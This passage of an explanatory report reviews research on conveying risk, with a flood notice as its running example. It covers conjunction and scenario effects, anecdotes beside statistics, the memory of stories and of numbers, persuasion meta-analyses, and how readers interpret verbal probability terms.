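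Asking for counts instead of percentages reduced the error, much as it does in the mammography problem. When the question asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher percentage. Only 25% did so when the question asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. That share fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A publisher describing a flood caused by snowmelt could likewise give the number of floods expected in 1,000 years and then how many of those would come from snowmelt.

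### Detailed forecasts

A story can distort professional forecasters' estimates too. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, and gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high. Students gave a similar pattern for a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They put the chance at 2.2% for a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused by a Californian earthquake.

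No one contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. The two averages can't both be right, but the lower one may be further from the truth. Analysts who read only about a suspension of relations may not have thought of Poland, and Tversky and Kahneman describe the earthquake as a reminder of how a disastrous flood could happen. A scenario can therefore correct an oversight as well as inflate an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios help people imagine events and see what is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to judge probability.

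A calculation shows how quickly detail lowers the true probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that heavy rain is on its way to the house by the river. The rain melts the snow, the river backs up behind the bridge, water reaches the house, the road floods and the power fails. Each step is 80% likely if the ones before it have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%

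There is a 67% chance that at least one step in the story won't happen, but a reader who finds every step likely may think the whole story is likely. The chance that the first three steps all happen is 51%, and adding the flooded road and the power cut reduces it by about a third.

The chance that the house floods is at least 51%, because water might also arrive in a way the scenario doesn't mention. Someone who reads only this scenario could overestimate the chance of the exact sequence and underestimate the chance of a flood. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios make outcomes that need a chain of likely steps seem more probable than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways.

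### Imagining an outcome

Readers of a scenario also picture the event, and this alone may change their estimates. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll describes an experiment run shortly before the 1976 US presidential election. Some undergraduates imagined Jimmy Carter winning, and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Each group gave the candidate it had imagined winning a better chance than the other group gave him, even though imagining a win provided no evidence that it would happen.

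Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily. Earlier researchers had thought that an event seemed more likely only after people had explained it and so linked it to causes. In 1982, Gregory and colleagues found that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe later. Derek Koehler reviewed such studies in 1991 and argued that people who explain or imagine an outcome temporarily treat it as true, which changes how they look for evidence and interpret it.

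Picturing a flood may still help a homeowner who treats a 26% chance of flooding as zero, but it could mislead one who already takes that risk seriously.

Scenarios don't always have more influence than frequencies. In 1989, Hendrickx, Vlek and Oppewal compared information about how often accidents had happened with descriptions of how they could happen, and found that both affected judgements of risk. In *HIV/STI risk communication*, people felt more susceptible to chlamydia after reading frequencies, while scenarios seemed to affect only those without an intimate relationship. Neither kind of information changed how susceptible people felt to HIV. The researchers suggest that the severity of the disease and defensive reactions may explain the pattern. Perhaps people who feel safe in a relationship don't see themselves in a story about catching an infection.

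### Anecdotes beside a statistic

The experiments on narrative bias come closest to the publisher's problem, because participants receive both a statistic and anecdotes about the same risk. In *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks*, Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues (2011) showed people a simulated bulletin board with ten genuine accounts of vaccination. When more of the accounts reported side effects, people thought the vaccination riskier and were less willing to have it. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the official risk (20% or 40%) and the number of accounts reporting side effects (two or four in ten). The accounts had more influence than the statistic. Emotional accounts raised the perceived risk more than unemotional ones, but richer accounts had no more effect than plainer ones.

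In 2015, Betsch and colleagues looked at what the accounts change. They told 277 students about an invented disease, "dysomeria", and a vaccine that caused side effects in either 5% or 40% of people. The students then read 20 short accounts, of which either one or eight described side effects such as dizziness or a week of fever. The other accounts were uneventful. In one, the writer went to the gym straight after the injection.

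The students answered three questions about the risk, and each question came first for about a third of them. The table shows how much the statistic and the accounts influenced these first answers, on a common scale where 0 means no influence.

| Question | Influence of the statistic | Influence of the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chance of side effects, in per cent? | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| What is the chance of side effects, from "almost zero" to "almost certain"? | 0.56 | 0.16 |
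| How risky is the vaccination? (a mark on a line without numbers) | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The percentages the students gave mostly followed the statistic, and the accounts had no statistically reliable effect on the answers in words. The accounts had more influence than the statistic only when the students rated how risky the vaccination was. On that question, accounts of side effects raised the ratings more than uneventful accounts lowered them.

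Betsch and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 464 people, all of whom learned that the risk was 20%. The accounts again influenced perceived risk, but not the percentages people gave first. Reading 20 accounts rather than 10 made no difference, as long as the same share reported side effects. Participants seem to have treated the accounts as a small survey and taken a proportion from it.

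Such a survey should change the estimate only slightly. Suppose the official 5% came from 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had side effects. Adding 20 more people, 8 of them with side effects, gives 58 out of 1,020, or 5.7%. Even this gives the accounts too much weight, because people who felt ill after an injection are probably more likely to write about it than people who felt fine.

### Why the split between probability and risk matters

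The accounts' effect on the rating of how risky the vaccination was matters to publishers because that rating also best predicted whether people intended to be vaccinated. In the first experiment, its correlation with intention was −0.43, compared with −0.22 for the percentages. In the second, the correlations were −0.41 and almost zero. People could give a sensible probability and still base their plans on an impression that came largely from the accounts. Reyna and colleagues found much the same with flu vaccination.

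A publisher who tests a flood notice by asking readers for the probability may therefore conclude that Ruth Dolan's story does no harm, because readers can answer correctly by remembering the number, as about 96% of the students did with the vaccine statistic. To learn whether the story changes what readers will do, the publisher also has to ask them how risky the house seems and whether they would buy insurance.

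The result is limited as evidence of bias. Unlike an estimated percentage, a rating of how risky the vaccine is has no correct answer, because it depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how probable it is. The higher correlation could also arise partly because people find it easier to keep their general willingness to have the vaccine consistent with a general rating of it than with a percentage. Nobody in these experiments faced a real injection, and in the first experiment perceived risk accounted for only about 19% of the variation in intentions.

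Betsch and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The effect was as strong among people who could skip the accounts, and 43 of 55 people chose to read them, so people weren't using the accounts just because an experimenter had made them read them. It also didn't matter whether the statistic came before or after the accounts.

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 61 papers, found that anecdotes persuade more than statistics when a threat is severe or affects the reader personally, and that statistics persuade more when people are less emotionally involved. Floods can be both severe and personal, so stories about them may persuade more than statistics.

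### Pictographs, warnings and the order of questions

The best-known remedy is a pictograph, a grid of small figures or squares with the coloured ones representing the people affected. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, tested it with prospective jurors in Philadelphia and travellers at Detroit's airport. Participants imagined having angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Bypass surgery would cure it in 75% of cases, and balloon angioplasty, a much smaller operation, in 50%.

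Participants also read testimonials from invented patients. Ubel's slides, *Communicating the Costs and Benefits of Medical Interventions*, include one from a man or woman who can walk to church again after a bypass and another from a disappointed tennis player. Three of four bypass patients were cured in the "representative" version, matching the statistic, compared with one of two in the "unrepresentative" version. Half of the angioplasty patients were cured in both versions.

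When the statistics appeared in prose, 41% of participants chose the bypass after reading representative testimonials, compared with 20% after unrepresentative ones. When the statistics came with a pictograph and a quiz, the figures were 38% and 44%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second study tested the pictograph and the quiz separately. The quiz, which covered the trade-off, made no difference (27% chose the bypass with it and 28% without), but the pictograph raised the share from 27% to 40%.

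This is a large effect for a simple picture, and the reason for it isn't clear. According to Ubel, people who saw the pictograph did no better on questions about the statistics, and it didn't matter how numerate they were. He suggests that the picture may change how the risks feel. If so, it counters the testimonials by also appealing to feeling. There is no correct share of people who should choose a bypass, so the pictograph may itself be a persuasive device.

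A pictograph does not always remove the influence of anecdotes. In the 2015 experiments, Betsch and colleagues showed all participants the vaccine statistic as a percentage and a pictograph of 100 elements, and the anecdotes still changed how risky the vaccination seemed. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Fagerlin and colleagues measured choices between treatments, not how risky each one felt. The vaccine experiments also had no group that saw no pictograph, so they can't show whether the pictograph reduced the bias.

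A warning about narrative bias may also reduce the influence of stories. Betsch, Renkewitz and Haase (2013), in *Effect of narrative reports about vaccine adverse events and bias-awareness disclaimers*, gave 458 people accounts from a simulated patient network, summary statistics or both. Information about side effects changed the perceived risk most when people saw both. People who had read a disclaimer about narrative bias were less influenced by the network. But for many of them the network included statistics, so the disclaimer may have made them more sceptical of the statistics as well as the stories.

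The 2015 experiments also suggest a remedy that requires only a change in the order of the questions, although the researchers were testing something else. When the students estimated the probability before rating the risk, the statistic influenced their risk ratings more than the accounts did (0.51 against 0.16). In the usual order, the accounts had more influence. A website could therefore ask homeowners how many of 100 similar houses they expect to flood over thirty years, show them the answer, and only then let them read about Ruth Dolan or choose an insurance policy. None of these studies tested this approach with floods.

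None of these remedies is dependable enough to make a badly chosen anecdote harmless. Anecdotes can keep their influence even when people also have decision aids, according to *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information or decision aids* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024).

### What an anecdote can add

An anecdote can contain real information, although all this research treats it as a source of error. A 5% risk of "adverse events" could mean a sore arm or a week in bed. Someone who learns from an anecdote that it means a week of fever, and then rates the vaccine as riskier, has not made a mistake. Ruth Dolan's story can inform a buyer in the same way.

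This is a good defence of some anecdotes, but it doesn't explain the results on vaccines. Betsch and colleagues chose accounts of moderate severity, varied how many of them reported side effects, and measured how severe people thought the side effects were. Severity strongly influenced perceived risk, as it should, but the share of accounts reporting side effects also had an influence after the researchers controlled for severity. People had inferred something about frequency from the accounts, although they already had a much better source.

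A publisher can often give the useful facts from an anecdote without telling the story. "Two feet of water in the kitchen and eleven months of repairs" fits on one line beside the 26%, and a range of typical depths and costs would be better still. These facts don't convey the experience of living in a wet house for most of a year. A buyer who has never been through a flood may need a person's account to imagine that, and could otherwise underestimate how bad it would be.

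Evidence that readers infer proportions from people's accounts suggests that, if the publisher uses such accounts, it should print several in the right ratio. For a 26% risk over thirty years, that means about three households that stayed dry for every one that flooded, like Ruth Dolan's. In the angina study, people who read testimonials in the right ratio chose the bypass about as often as people who saw the pictograph. The method is impractical for rare events, since an annual risk of 1% would need 99 accounts of years without a flood for every account of a year with one.

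## Studies of memory and persuasion

In the vaccine experiments, people judged the risk with the statistic and the accounts fresh in their minds. A homeowner may read a flood notice in March and choose an insurance policy in September, so the notice's effect also depends on what the homeowner remembers by then. People remember stories better than statistics, although this advantage depends on what else they have to remember. Researchers have also spent decades comparing how well stories and statistics persuade, and the average difference is small.

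### Product reviews a day later

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann report that statistics lost 73% of their effect on people's beliefs within a day, while stories lost only 32%. Their 2022 working paper of the same name describes the experiments in detail.

The 985 participants in the main experiment considered three invented products, such as a restaurant. Each review of a product was either positive or negative, and participants estimated the chance that a review picked at random would be positive. They knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the best answer without further information was 50%.

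For one product, participants then received a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they received a story, which gave the verdict of one randomly selected review and described the customer's experience in six or seven sentences. In one story, a man called Justin waited a long time, got stale fish from a rude waiter, and decided never to go back. Participants learned nothing more about the third product. They gave their estimates immediately, and again the next day without seeing the information a second time. They knew that both rounds counted towards a possible $30 prize.

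The researchers measured how far each estimate moved from 50% in the direction of the evidence.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift straight away (percentage points) | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Average shift a day later (percentage points) | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Participants who remembered the kind of information and whether it was positive or negative | 27% | 61% |

At first, statistics moved people's estimates more than single reviews did, as they should, because several reviews are better evidence than one. Bayes' rule, applied to the numbers alone, gives average shifts of 22.0 points for the statistics and 18.7 for the single reviews, so people's first answers were about right. By the next day, a single review was moving estimates more than twice as far as the statistics. Forgetting had made people's estimates less accurate in both cases, but much less accurate for the statistics.

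Only 7% of participants could repeat the statistic, while 45% mentioned details of the story unprompted. Emotion seems to explain only part of this, since 49% of people still remembered the review correctly when the story's details were neutral. People typically spent 42 seconds on the stories and 32 on the statistics, but the time spent had little to do with how quickly the effect faded.

Each participant's story and statistic were about different products, so the experiment can't show what people would believe a day after reading a conflicting statistic and anecdote about the same house.

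### Similarity and interference

Graeber and colleagues explain the gap with a model of recall. A question such as "how good is the restaurant?" acts as a prompt, and people are more likely to retrieve a memory the more it resembles the prompt. Irrelevant memories that also resemble the prompt get in the way, which psychologists call interference. In simplified form:

chance of recalling the right memory = its similarity to the prompt ÷ the total similarity of all memories to the prompt

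As an invented example, suppose the right memory has a similarity of 0.9 and memories of two other products have 0.6 each. The chance of recalling the right one is 0.9 ÷ 2.1, or 43%. If the other two have a similarity of only 0.1 each, the chance rises to 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or 82%. Someone who recalls the wrong memory has no relevant information, so their estimate returns to 50%.

In this model, Justin's story is easy to retrieve because stale fish fits only the restaurant, while "4 of 13" could just as well describe the bicycle or the video game.

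The researchers tested the model by varying the number of products that people could confuse with one another. When people considered only one product, the effects of stories and statistics on beliefs faded by about the same amount. With three products, the effect of statistics faded more than the effect of stories, and the difference was larger with six. As the number of products rose, people remembered fewer of the statistics but almost as many of the stories. People had no more information to remember with six products than with three, because the extra products came with none.

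Stories interfered with each other too. In another experiment, everyone read three stories, about a bar, a restaurant and a café, and was tested on the one about the bar. 47% of people remembered the bar review correctly when the other two stories were about food and service, compared with 37% when all three were about interior design. Even with the more varied stories, the bar story's effect on beliefs fell overnight from 18.7 points to 4.4, a loss of about 76%, which is as large as the loss for statistics in the main experiment. A story may therefore have little advantage over statistics when it is one of several.

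People also forgot more when the prompts named three similar products (Restaurants A, B and C) than when they named three different ones (a restaurant, a bicycle and a video game).

In a further experiment, the researchers asked some participants to imagine and describe a typical review that fitted the statistic, or the single bare verdict, they had just received. These descriptions contained no new evidence and didn't change people's first estimates. The next day, however, the estimates of those who had imagined a review were still 7.3 points from 50%, compared with 5.4 for those who hadn't, and 43% remembered the information correctly, compared with 33%. People can apparently make a number more memorable by adding details of their own, although the benefit was modest.

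The 2024 version of the paper concludes that people recall a story better when its content is closer to the prompt. The evidence for this was weaker in the 2022 version, where 40% of people remembered a story about the bar whose content had nothing to do with bars, compared with 47% for an ordinary bar story, a difference that could be due to chance.

Forgetting was close to all or nothing. Whichever format they had seen, people who remembered which kind of information they had received, and whether it was good or bad, gave nearly the same estimates on both days, while those who had forgotten this returned to about 50%. Hardly anyone could repeat the exact statistic, so a rough memory such as "mostly bad reviews" was evidently enough to preserve the estimate, as fuzzy-trace theory would predict.

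The experiment is probably a harsher test of memory than a printed notice would be, because Graeber and colleagues excluded anyone who had written the information down, whereas a homeowner can keep the letter. But a homeowner who forgets the 26% chance of a flood will return to whatever they believed before, which may be that the river never floods, rather than to 50%. Going by the model, it would help to give one main figure instead of five, link it to something particular to the house, and repeat it when the insurance is due for renewal. None of these experiments tested memory after more than a day, so it is unknown how much of either format a homeowner would remember from March to September.

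### Stories and textbook prose

Researchers have usually tested whether stories are easier to remember by comparing them with expository text, which explains a subject as an essay or a textbook does. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) pooled 150 such comparisons from 37 articles, with 33,078 participants. On average, people scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on the stories. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a story did better than about 71% of those who read expository text. The advantage was larger for memory (0.72) than for comprehension (0.48), but this difference could be due to chance.

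One reason may be that stories resemble everyday life, so readers can infer what the author leaves out. Someone who reads that a character's friends didn't invite her to their party knows she will be hurt, even if the author doesn't mention it. Few readers could infer a step missing from an explanation of how hydrologists estimate a 1% flood.

The size of this meta-analysis makes the evidence look stronger than it is. About three-quarters of the participants came from one article about a school reading test, although leaving out any single study barely changed the average. Only four studies tested people after a delay. The less precise studies tended to find larger benefits for memory, perhaps because journals were less likely to publish small studies that found no benefit.

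Only 28% of the comparisons came from studies that tried to match the content of the two texts. A story about a lost dog may be easier to remember than an essay about photosynthesis simply because dogs are more familiar. When researchers did try to match the content, the average advantage of stories was about the same, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no advantage. Freeman and colleagues used the same facts in both versions of their drug study and found only a slight benefit for memory. Mar and colleagues warn against forcing all information into stories.

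### Stories that survive a correction

A story's lasting influence is a drawback if the story turns out to be wrong or irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories* (2026), Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann asked 1,500 people to estimate what percentage of analysts had a good opinion of each of four invented companies. For each company, participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a paragraph explaining it. They knew there was a 50% chance that the analyst was talking about a different company. After estimating, they learned whether this was so and estimated again.

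When the analyst had been talking about a different company, the verdict and the explanation were both irrelevant, so the right answer was 50%. People who had seen only the verdict were still off by an average of 1.3 points, in the direction of the verdict. People who had also read or heard the explanation were off by 4.2 points. The explanation had a similar effect when people knew before seeing it that it was irrelevant, and when they had to confirm that they had read the correction, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause.

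People were also more confident after the discredited stories than after the discredited verdicts, although their estimates were less accurate. About a third of the average effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them. Asking readers whether an anecdote affected their judgement is therefore not a reliable test.

Musolff and colleagues suggest that a glowing account of one company reminds people of other successful companies, which raises their expectations in general. When people learn that the account is irrelevant, they can discard its verdict on that company but don't fully lower their general expectations again. Two further experiments fit this explanation. In one, paragraphs with more neutral wording had no reliable lasting effect. In the other, people described a company aloud, and their tone of voice reflected a discredited story about twice as strongly as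 a discredited verdict given without a story.

The remaining effect is small, and the researchers measured it within minutes, so it isn't a result about memory. They compared the stories with a single analyst's verdict, not a summary of many cases, so the result can't show that stories outlast discredited statistics. The "stories" were also barely narratives. One praised a company's executives for their "vision and operational discipline" without describing any particular event. Vivid praise or criticism may survive a correction whether or not it comes in a story.

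Publishers should still check an anecdote before printing it. If one reported that the river had flooded Ruth Dolan's kitchen, and the cause was actually a burst water main, some readers might remain slightly too worried about the river even after a correction.

### What the persuasion meta-analyses found

Many studies have compared how well stories and statistics persuade people. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion*, a recent review, examined 17 meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023. Some of the best-known meta-analyses appear to contradict each other.

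Allen and Preiss (1997), in *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis*, combined 15 investigations and found that statistics were more persuasive than narratives. The average correlation between format and persuasion was 0.101, where 0 would mean that format made no difference. This is roughly as if statistics persuaded 55 people in every 100 and narratives persuaded 45.

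Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, later examined beliefs, attitudes and intentions separately. They found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on intentions. They argue that statistics, beliefs and attitudes mainly involve thinking, and that narratives and intentions mainly involve feeling. This explanation separates thinking from feeling as dual-process theory does, and it has the same weakness, since an intention to buy flood insurance can depend on the price as well as on dread. But the pattern resembles narrative bias in the vaccine experiments, where accounts of side effects mainly changed the rating that best predicted people's intentions.

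The largest direct comparison, Xu (2023), found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between narratives and statistics. It combined 65 comparisons from 50 studies, with 13,113 participants, and the average correlation was 0.016 (95% interval −0.014 to 0.045). Even the upper end of that interval is equivalent to only about 52 people in 100 being persuaded by one format and 48 in 100 by the other. The two formats didn't differ reliably in health messages as a whole or in messages about other subjects, but narratives had an advantage in health messages that encouraged prevention.

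Environmental messages are the closest of these to flood notices. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* that narratives increased perceived risk and intentions to act, and that the effect on perceived risk was stronger when the message was a video. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on the circumstances and was stronger when the figures were local. An estimate for a single house is very local, so it may persuade better than a national average.

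### How the meta-analyses can disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging different outcomes. Someone can come to believe that floods are common without planning to do anything about them. If statistics are better at changing beliefs and narratives are better at changing intentions, the average difference in a meta-analysis that combines both outcomes may be near zero. The result will depend on how many studies of each outcome it includes. Xu's average could therefore mean that format hardly ever matters, or that statistics work better in some studies and narratives in others.

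The topics differ too. Freling and colleagues found that anecdotes do better when a threat is severe or personal. If so, a collection with many studies of frightening diseases should favour narratives, and one with many studies of dull subjects should favour statistics. People reading about a flood in their own street may respond more like participants in the disease studies, but the same people may feel much less when reading a notice about a house they have no plans to buy.

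A third reason is that researchers can't easily turn a statistic into a story while keeping everything else the same. Clark and colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote pairs of arguments about banking, education and losing weight. Before their main experiments, they asked people to rate the quality of each argument on a seven-point scale. The two banking arguments got similar ratings, but the weight-loss narrative scored 5.37 and the statistical version 4.63, so they dropped that pair from their later studies. Without such a check, researchers could credit the narrative format with an advantage that came from better advice.

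Even the banking arguments contained different facts. The statistical version said that 80% of the bank's customers were satisfied, while the narrative described a banker who found a customer a loan that saved him thousands of dollars. A reader who prefers the narrative may do so because of the savings rather than because it is a story. Combining more studies in a meta-analysis can reduce chance error, but it can't remove a difference in content that many of the studies share.

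For these reasons, the meta-analyses don't give a publisher a general rule for choosing the more persuasive format. But the findings on intentions, prevention and environmental risk suggest that a good anecdote would make some homeowners more eager to act.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Whether it is good to persuade homeowners depends on what they are being urged to do. At a 1% annual chance, a $50,000 flood costs an average of $500 a year. Insurance against it would be a bargain at $400 a year, but at $2,000 it would be a poor deal for anyone who could afford the repairs. If Ruth Dolan's story sold more policies than the 1% figure did, a persuasion study would rate the story as more effective at either price.

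Both Graeber and colleagues and Musolff and colleagues set the rules of their tasks, so they could compare people's beliefs with a right answer. A persuasion study that measures only whether people like a proposal more, or intend to follow it, has no right answer to compare against, so it can't distinguish readers who understood the evidence from readers who were misled by it. Communicators seem to know that persuading and informing call for different messages, since Musolff and colleagues cite research in which experts chose words over numbers more often when they wanted to persuade.

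The two aims can coincide only for readers who underestimate the risk. A publisher who doesn't know who those readers are can't tell from a rise in insurance sales whether the notice improved anyone's understanding.

### Impressions of the speaker

Format also affects what people think of the person giving the information. In one experiment by Clark and colleagues, 235 students read about John, who asks an acquaintance, Dave, whether to open a bank account. Dave recommends the bank using either the satisfaction figure or the story about the loan. The students rated Dave's warmth (for example, how friendly and sincere he seemed) and competence on scales from 1 to 5.

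Dave's average warmth rating was 3.80 when he told the story and 3.70 when he gave the statistics. His average competence rating was 3.38 with the story and 3.65 with the statistics. In two further experiments, the statistics again raised his competence rating, by 0.11 and 0.24 points. The story raised his warmth rating by 0.13 points in one and 0.03 in the other, so the effect on competence looks more dependable.

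These differences are small, but they can influence whom people choose to work with. In two other experiments, participants preferred to work on cooperative tasks with people who had offered stories, and on competitive tasks with people who had offered statistics.

A flood agency needs readers to believe it can estimate a risk, so seeming competent probably matters more to it than seeming a little warmer. A notice with only Ruth Dolan's story could make the agency seem slightly less expert just when it asks people to trust its model. But readers may judge an agency differently from an acquaintance, and many will have formed an opinion of it long before the letter arrives.

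## Studies of words used in place of numbers

A flood agency that doubts homeowners will understand "26% over thirty years" might write "flooding is unlikely" instead. That label is not a story, so the evidence for stories doesn't support using it. Choosing words over numbers is a separate decision from choosing a story over a list, since Ruth Dolan's story could include the 26% and a list could use only words like "unlikely" and "rare".

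### How readers interpret probability words

On average, people interpret probability words sensibly. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) lists averages from an earlier review of health studies: 72% for "likely", 43% for "possible", 18% for "unlikely" and 10% for "rare".

Individual readers differ widely around these averages. In one experiment, a quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Readers disagree especially about "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites earlier studies in which some people placed it near zero and others near 50%. Writers seldom notice these differences because they assume that everyone understands the words as they do.

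Some organisations have tried to solve this by giving each word an official definition, but the definitions conflict. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared lists used by American and British intelligence agencies and found that their definitions differed for every phrase. The table applies those two lists and two others to the house by the river.

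| Official list | 1% chance (one year) | 26% chance (thirty years) |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| European Commission, for side effects of medicines | Common | Very common |
| US National Intelligence Council | Remote | Unlikely |
| UK Defence Intelligence | Remote or highly unlikely | Realistic possibility |

Each list may suit its own subject, since a side effect that occurs in 1% of patients is common compared with most side effects. But a homeowner who reads "unlikely" in a flood notice doesn't know which list the writer was using, if any.

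### The climate panel's vocabulary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for policymakers, has the best-studied list of probability terms. The seven terms range from "virtually certain" (above 99%) to "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%). The panel chose words partly because its authors can't always agree on a precise probability, and a word can cover the range of their opinions.

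*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the panel's words for probability as the panel intends. At the University of Illinois, 223 people read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and said what probability they thought the authors had in mind. Some saw only the sentences, some could also open the panel's table of definitions whenever they liked, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the probability word in every sentence.

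When the sentence didn't include the range, 53% of people's best estimates fell outside the panel's definitions, although about half of these participants could open the table. Including the range reduced this to 41%. The panel uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%. Without the range, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". With the range, it was 17%, which was still above the 10% limit given in the sentence.

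Some of the sentences were confusing. The researchers had reworded four sentences so that each word appeared equally often, and one now said that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. Readers could easily lose track of the negatives. But the other two sentences with "very unlikely" kept the panel's wording, and the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word.

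A much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), had similar results across 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. It collected almost 11,000 valid responses, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the ranges brought the estimates closer to the panel's definitions and made them more similar across languages.

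Another approach is to change the definitions to match how people already use the words. Ho and colleagues did this with the American answers, then tried the new definitions on British and Australian readers. About a quarter of those readers' estimates fell within the panel's ranges, and 40% to 50% fell within the new ones. Some of this gain came from widening the ranges. The range for "very likely", for example, started at 65% or 75%, depending on the method, instead of 90%. A wider range is easier to match but gives the reader less information. With either method, "likely" also included chances below 50%, which few writers would intend.

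### Side effects in medicine leaflets

Trials of medicine leaflets have compared words with numbers more directly. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials. Participants read short leaflets that were identical except that some used a European Commission term for how often a side effect occurred and others gave a number.

People who read the words gave much higher estimates than people who read numbers. The average difference was 35 percentage points for "common" side effects, 32 for "very common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". In a trial with 120 patients taking statins, described in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, the average estimate was 34.2% for "common" and 8.1% for the equivalent number. People who read numbers were also more satisfied with the information and more willing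 to take the medicine, across the trials that measured these outcomes.

Giving people numbers didn't guarantee accurate answers either. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of people could state the correct probability just after reading it.

These trials are stronger evidence against the Commission's definitions than against words in general. The Commission uses "common" for side effects that occur in 1% to 10% of patients, but readers in Jackson and colleagues' table took it to mean 59% on average. A better-chosen word would mislead less, but there may be no good word for a very small risk. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients took "almost never" to mean about 10% and "rarely" to mean 7.5%, both far too high for a side effect that occurs in one patient in 5,000.

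The trials also have limits. Two British research groups ran all of them, most participants only imagined taking the drug, and nobody measured what people later did.

Readers took the panel's "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended and the Commission's "rare" to mean a higher one, so their estimates in both climate and medicine were too close to the middle of the scale. If this holds for floods, a homeowner who reads that a flood this year is "very unlikely" may imagine a chance well above 1%. That could offset the tendency to dismiss small risks, but the homeowner would still misunderstand the probability.

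### Choosing words to persuade

In all these studies, the writer was trying to inform, but writers who want to persuade have a further reason to choose words over numbers. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*. The *American Economic Review* has since accepted the paper, and Wang is now listed as Victor de Chaisemartin.

The first experiment had 500 pairs of American adults. One person in each pair, the sender, knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. The other, the receiver, guessed that chance from the sender's message. Senders wrote one message with a number ("66 percent") and, in the main version, another with one of 13 words or phrases ("probable"). They then said which they preferred to send. Some senders earned more if the receiver guessed accurately, some if the guess was high, and some if it was low.

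Senders who benefited from accurate guesses chose words instead of numbers 14% of the time. An incentive to push the guess up or down raised that share by 25 percentage points.

In the second experiment, about 145 academic social scientists described the measured effects of real policy programmes to 66 policymakers. According to Policymakers Lab's summary of the study, *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, the scientists used words instead of numbers 12.5% of the time when they were trying to be accurate and 41% of the time when they were trying to make the effect seem large.

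Thaler and colleagues think senders chose words to avoid lying. A sender who knows that the true chance is 57 percent can defend calling the outcome "probable", but would be lying if they said "66 percent". Even with an incentive to exaggerate, senders in the first experiment stayed within three points of the truth in about three-quarters of their numerical messages. Senders who preferred words slanted their verbal messages more than their numerical ones. Senders were also more likely to choose words when the truth was bad for them.

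Half of the senders in the first experiment chose between an exact number and a ten-point range, such as "between 55 and 65 percent", rather than between an exact number and a word. An incentive to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. Senders therefore seem to value imprecision itself, which words and ranges both provide.

The slanted messages moved receivers' guesses, which were 22.7 points higher when the sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one. Many of the messages contained numbers, so this difference isn't the effect of words alone, but verbal messages moved guesses further from the truth. Half of the receivers knew what their sender stood to gain but didn't allow for it enough. In Dizikes (2026), *Confirmed*, de Chaisemartin says that telling people about the agenda "doesn't do very much".

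Someone selling the house by the river could call the 26% chance of a flood "unlikely", and someone selling insurance could call it "a realistic possibility". Both descriptions appear in official lists, so neither seller would be lying. A buyer who sees only the word can't tell how much the seller's interests, rather than the risk, influenced the choice.

A fixed vocabulary can limit this freedom if the publisher defines the words before seeing the prediction. But the climate panel's definitions overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66%, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Budescu has recommended categories that don't overlap.

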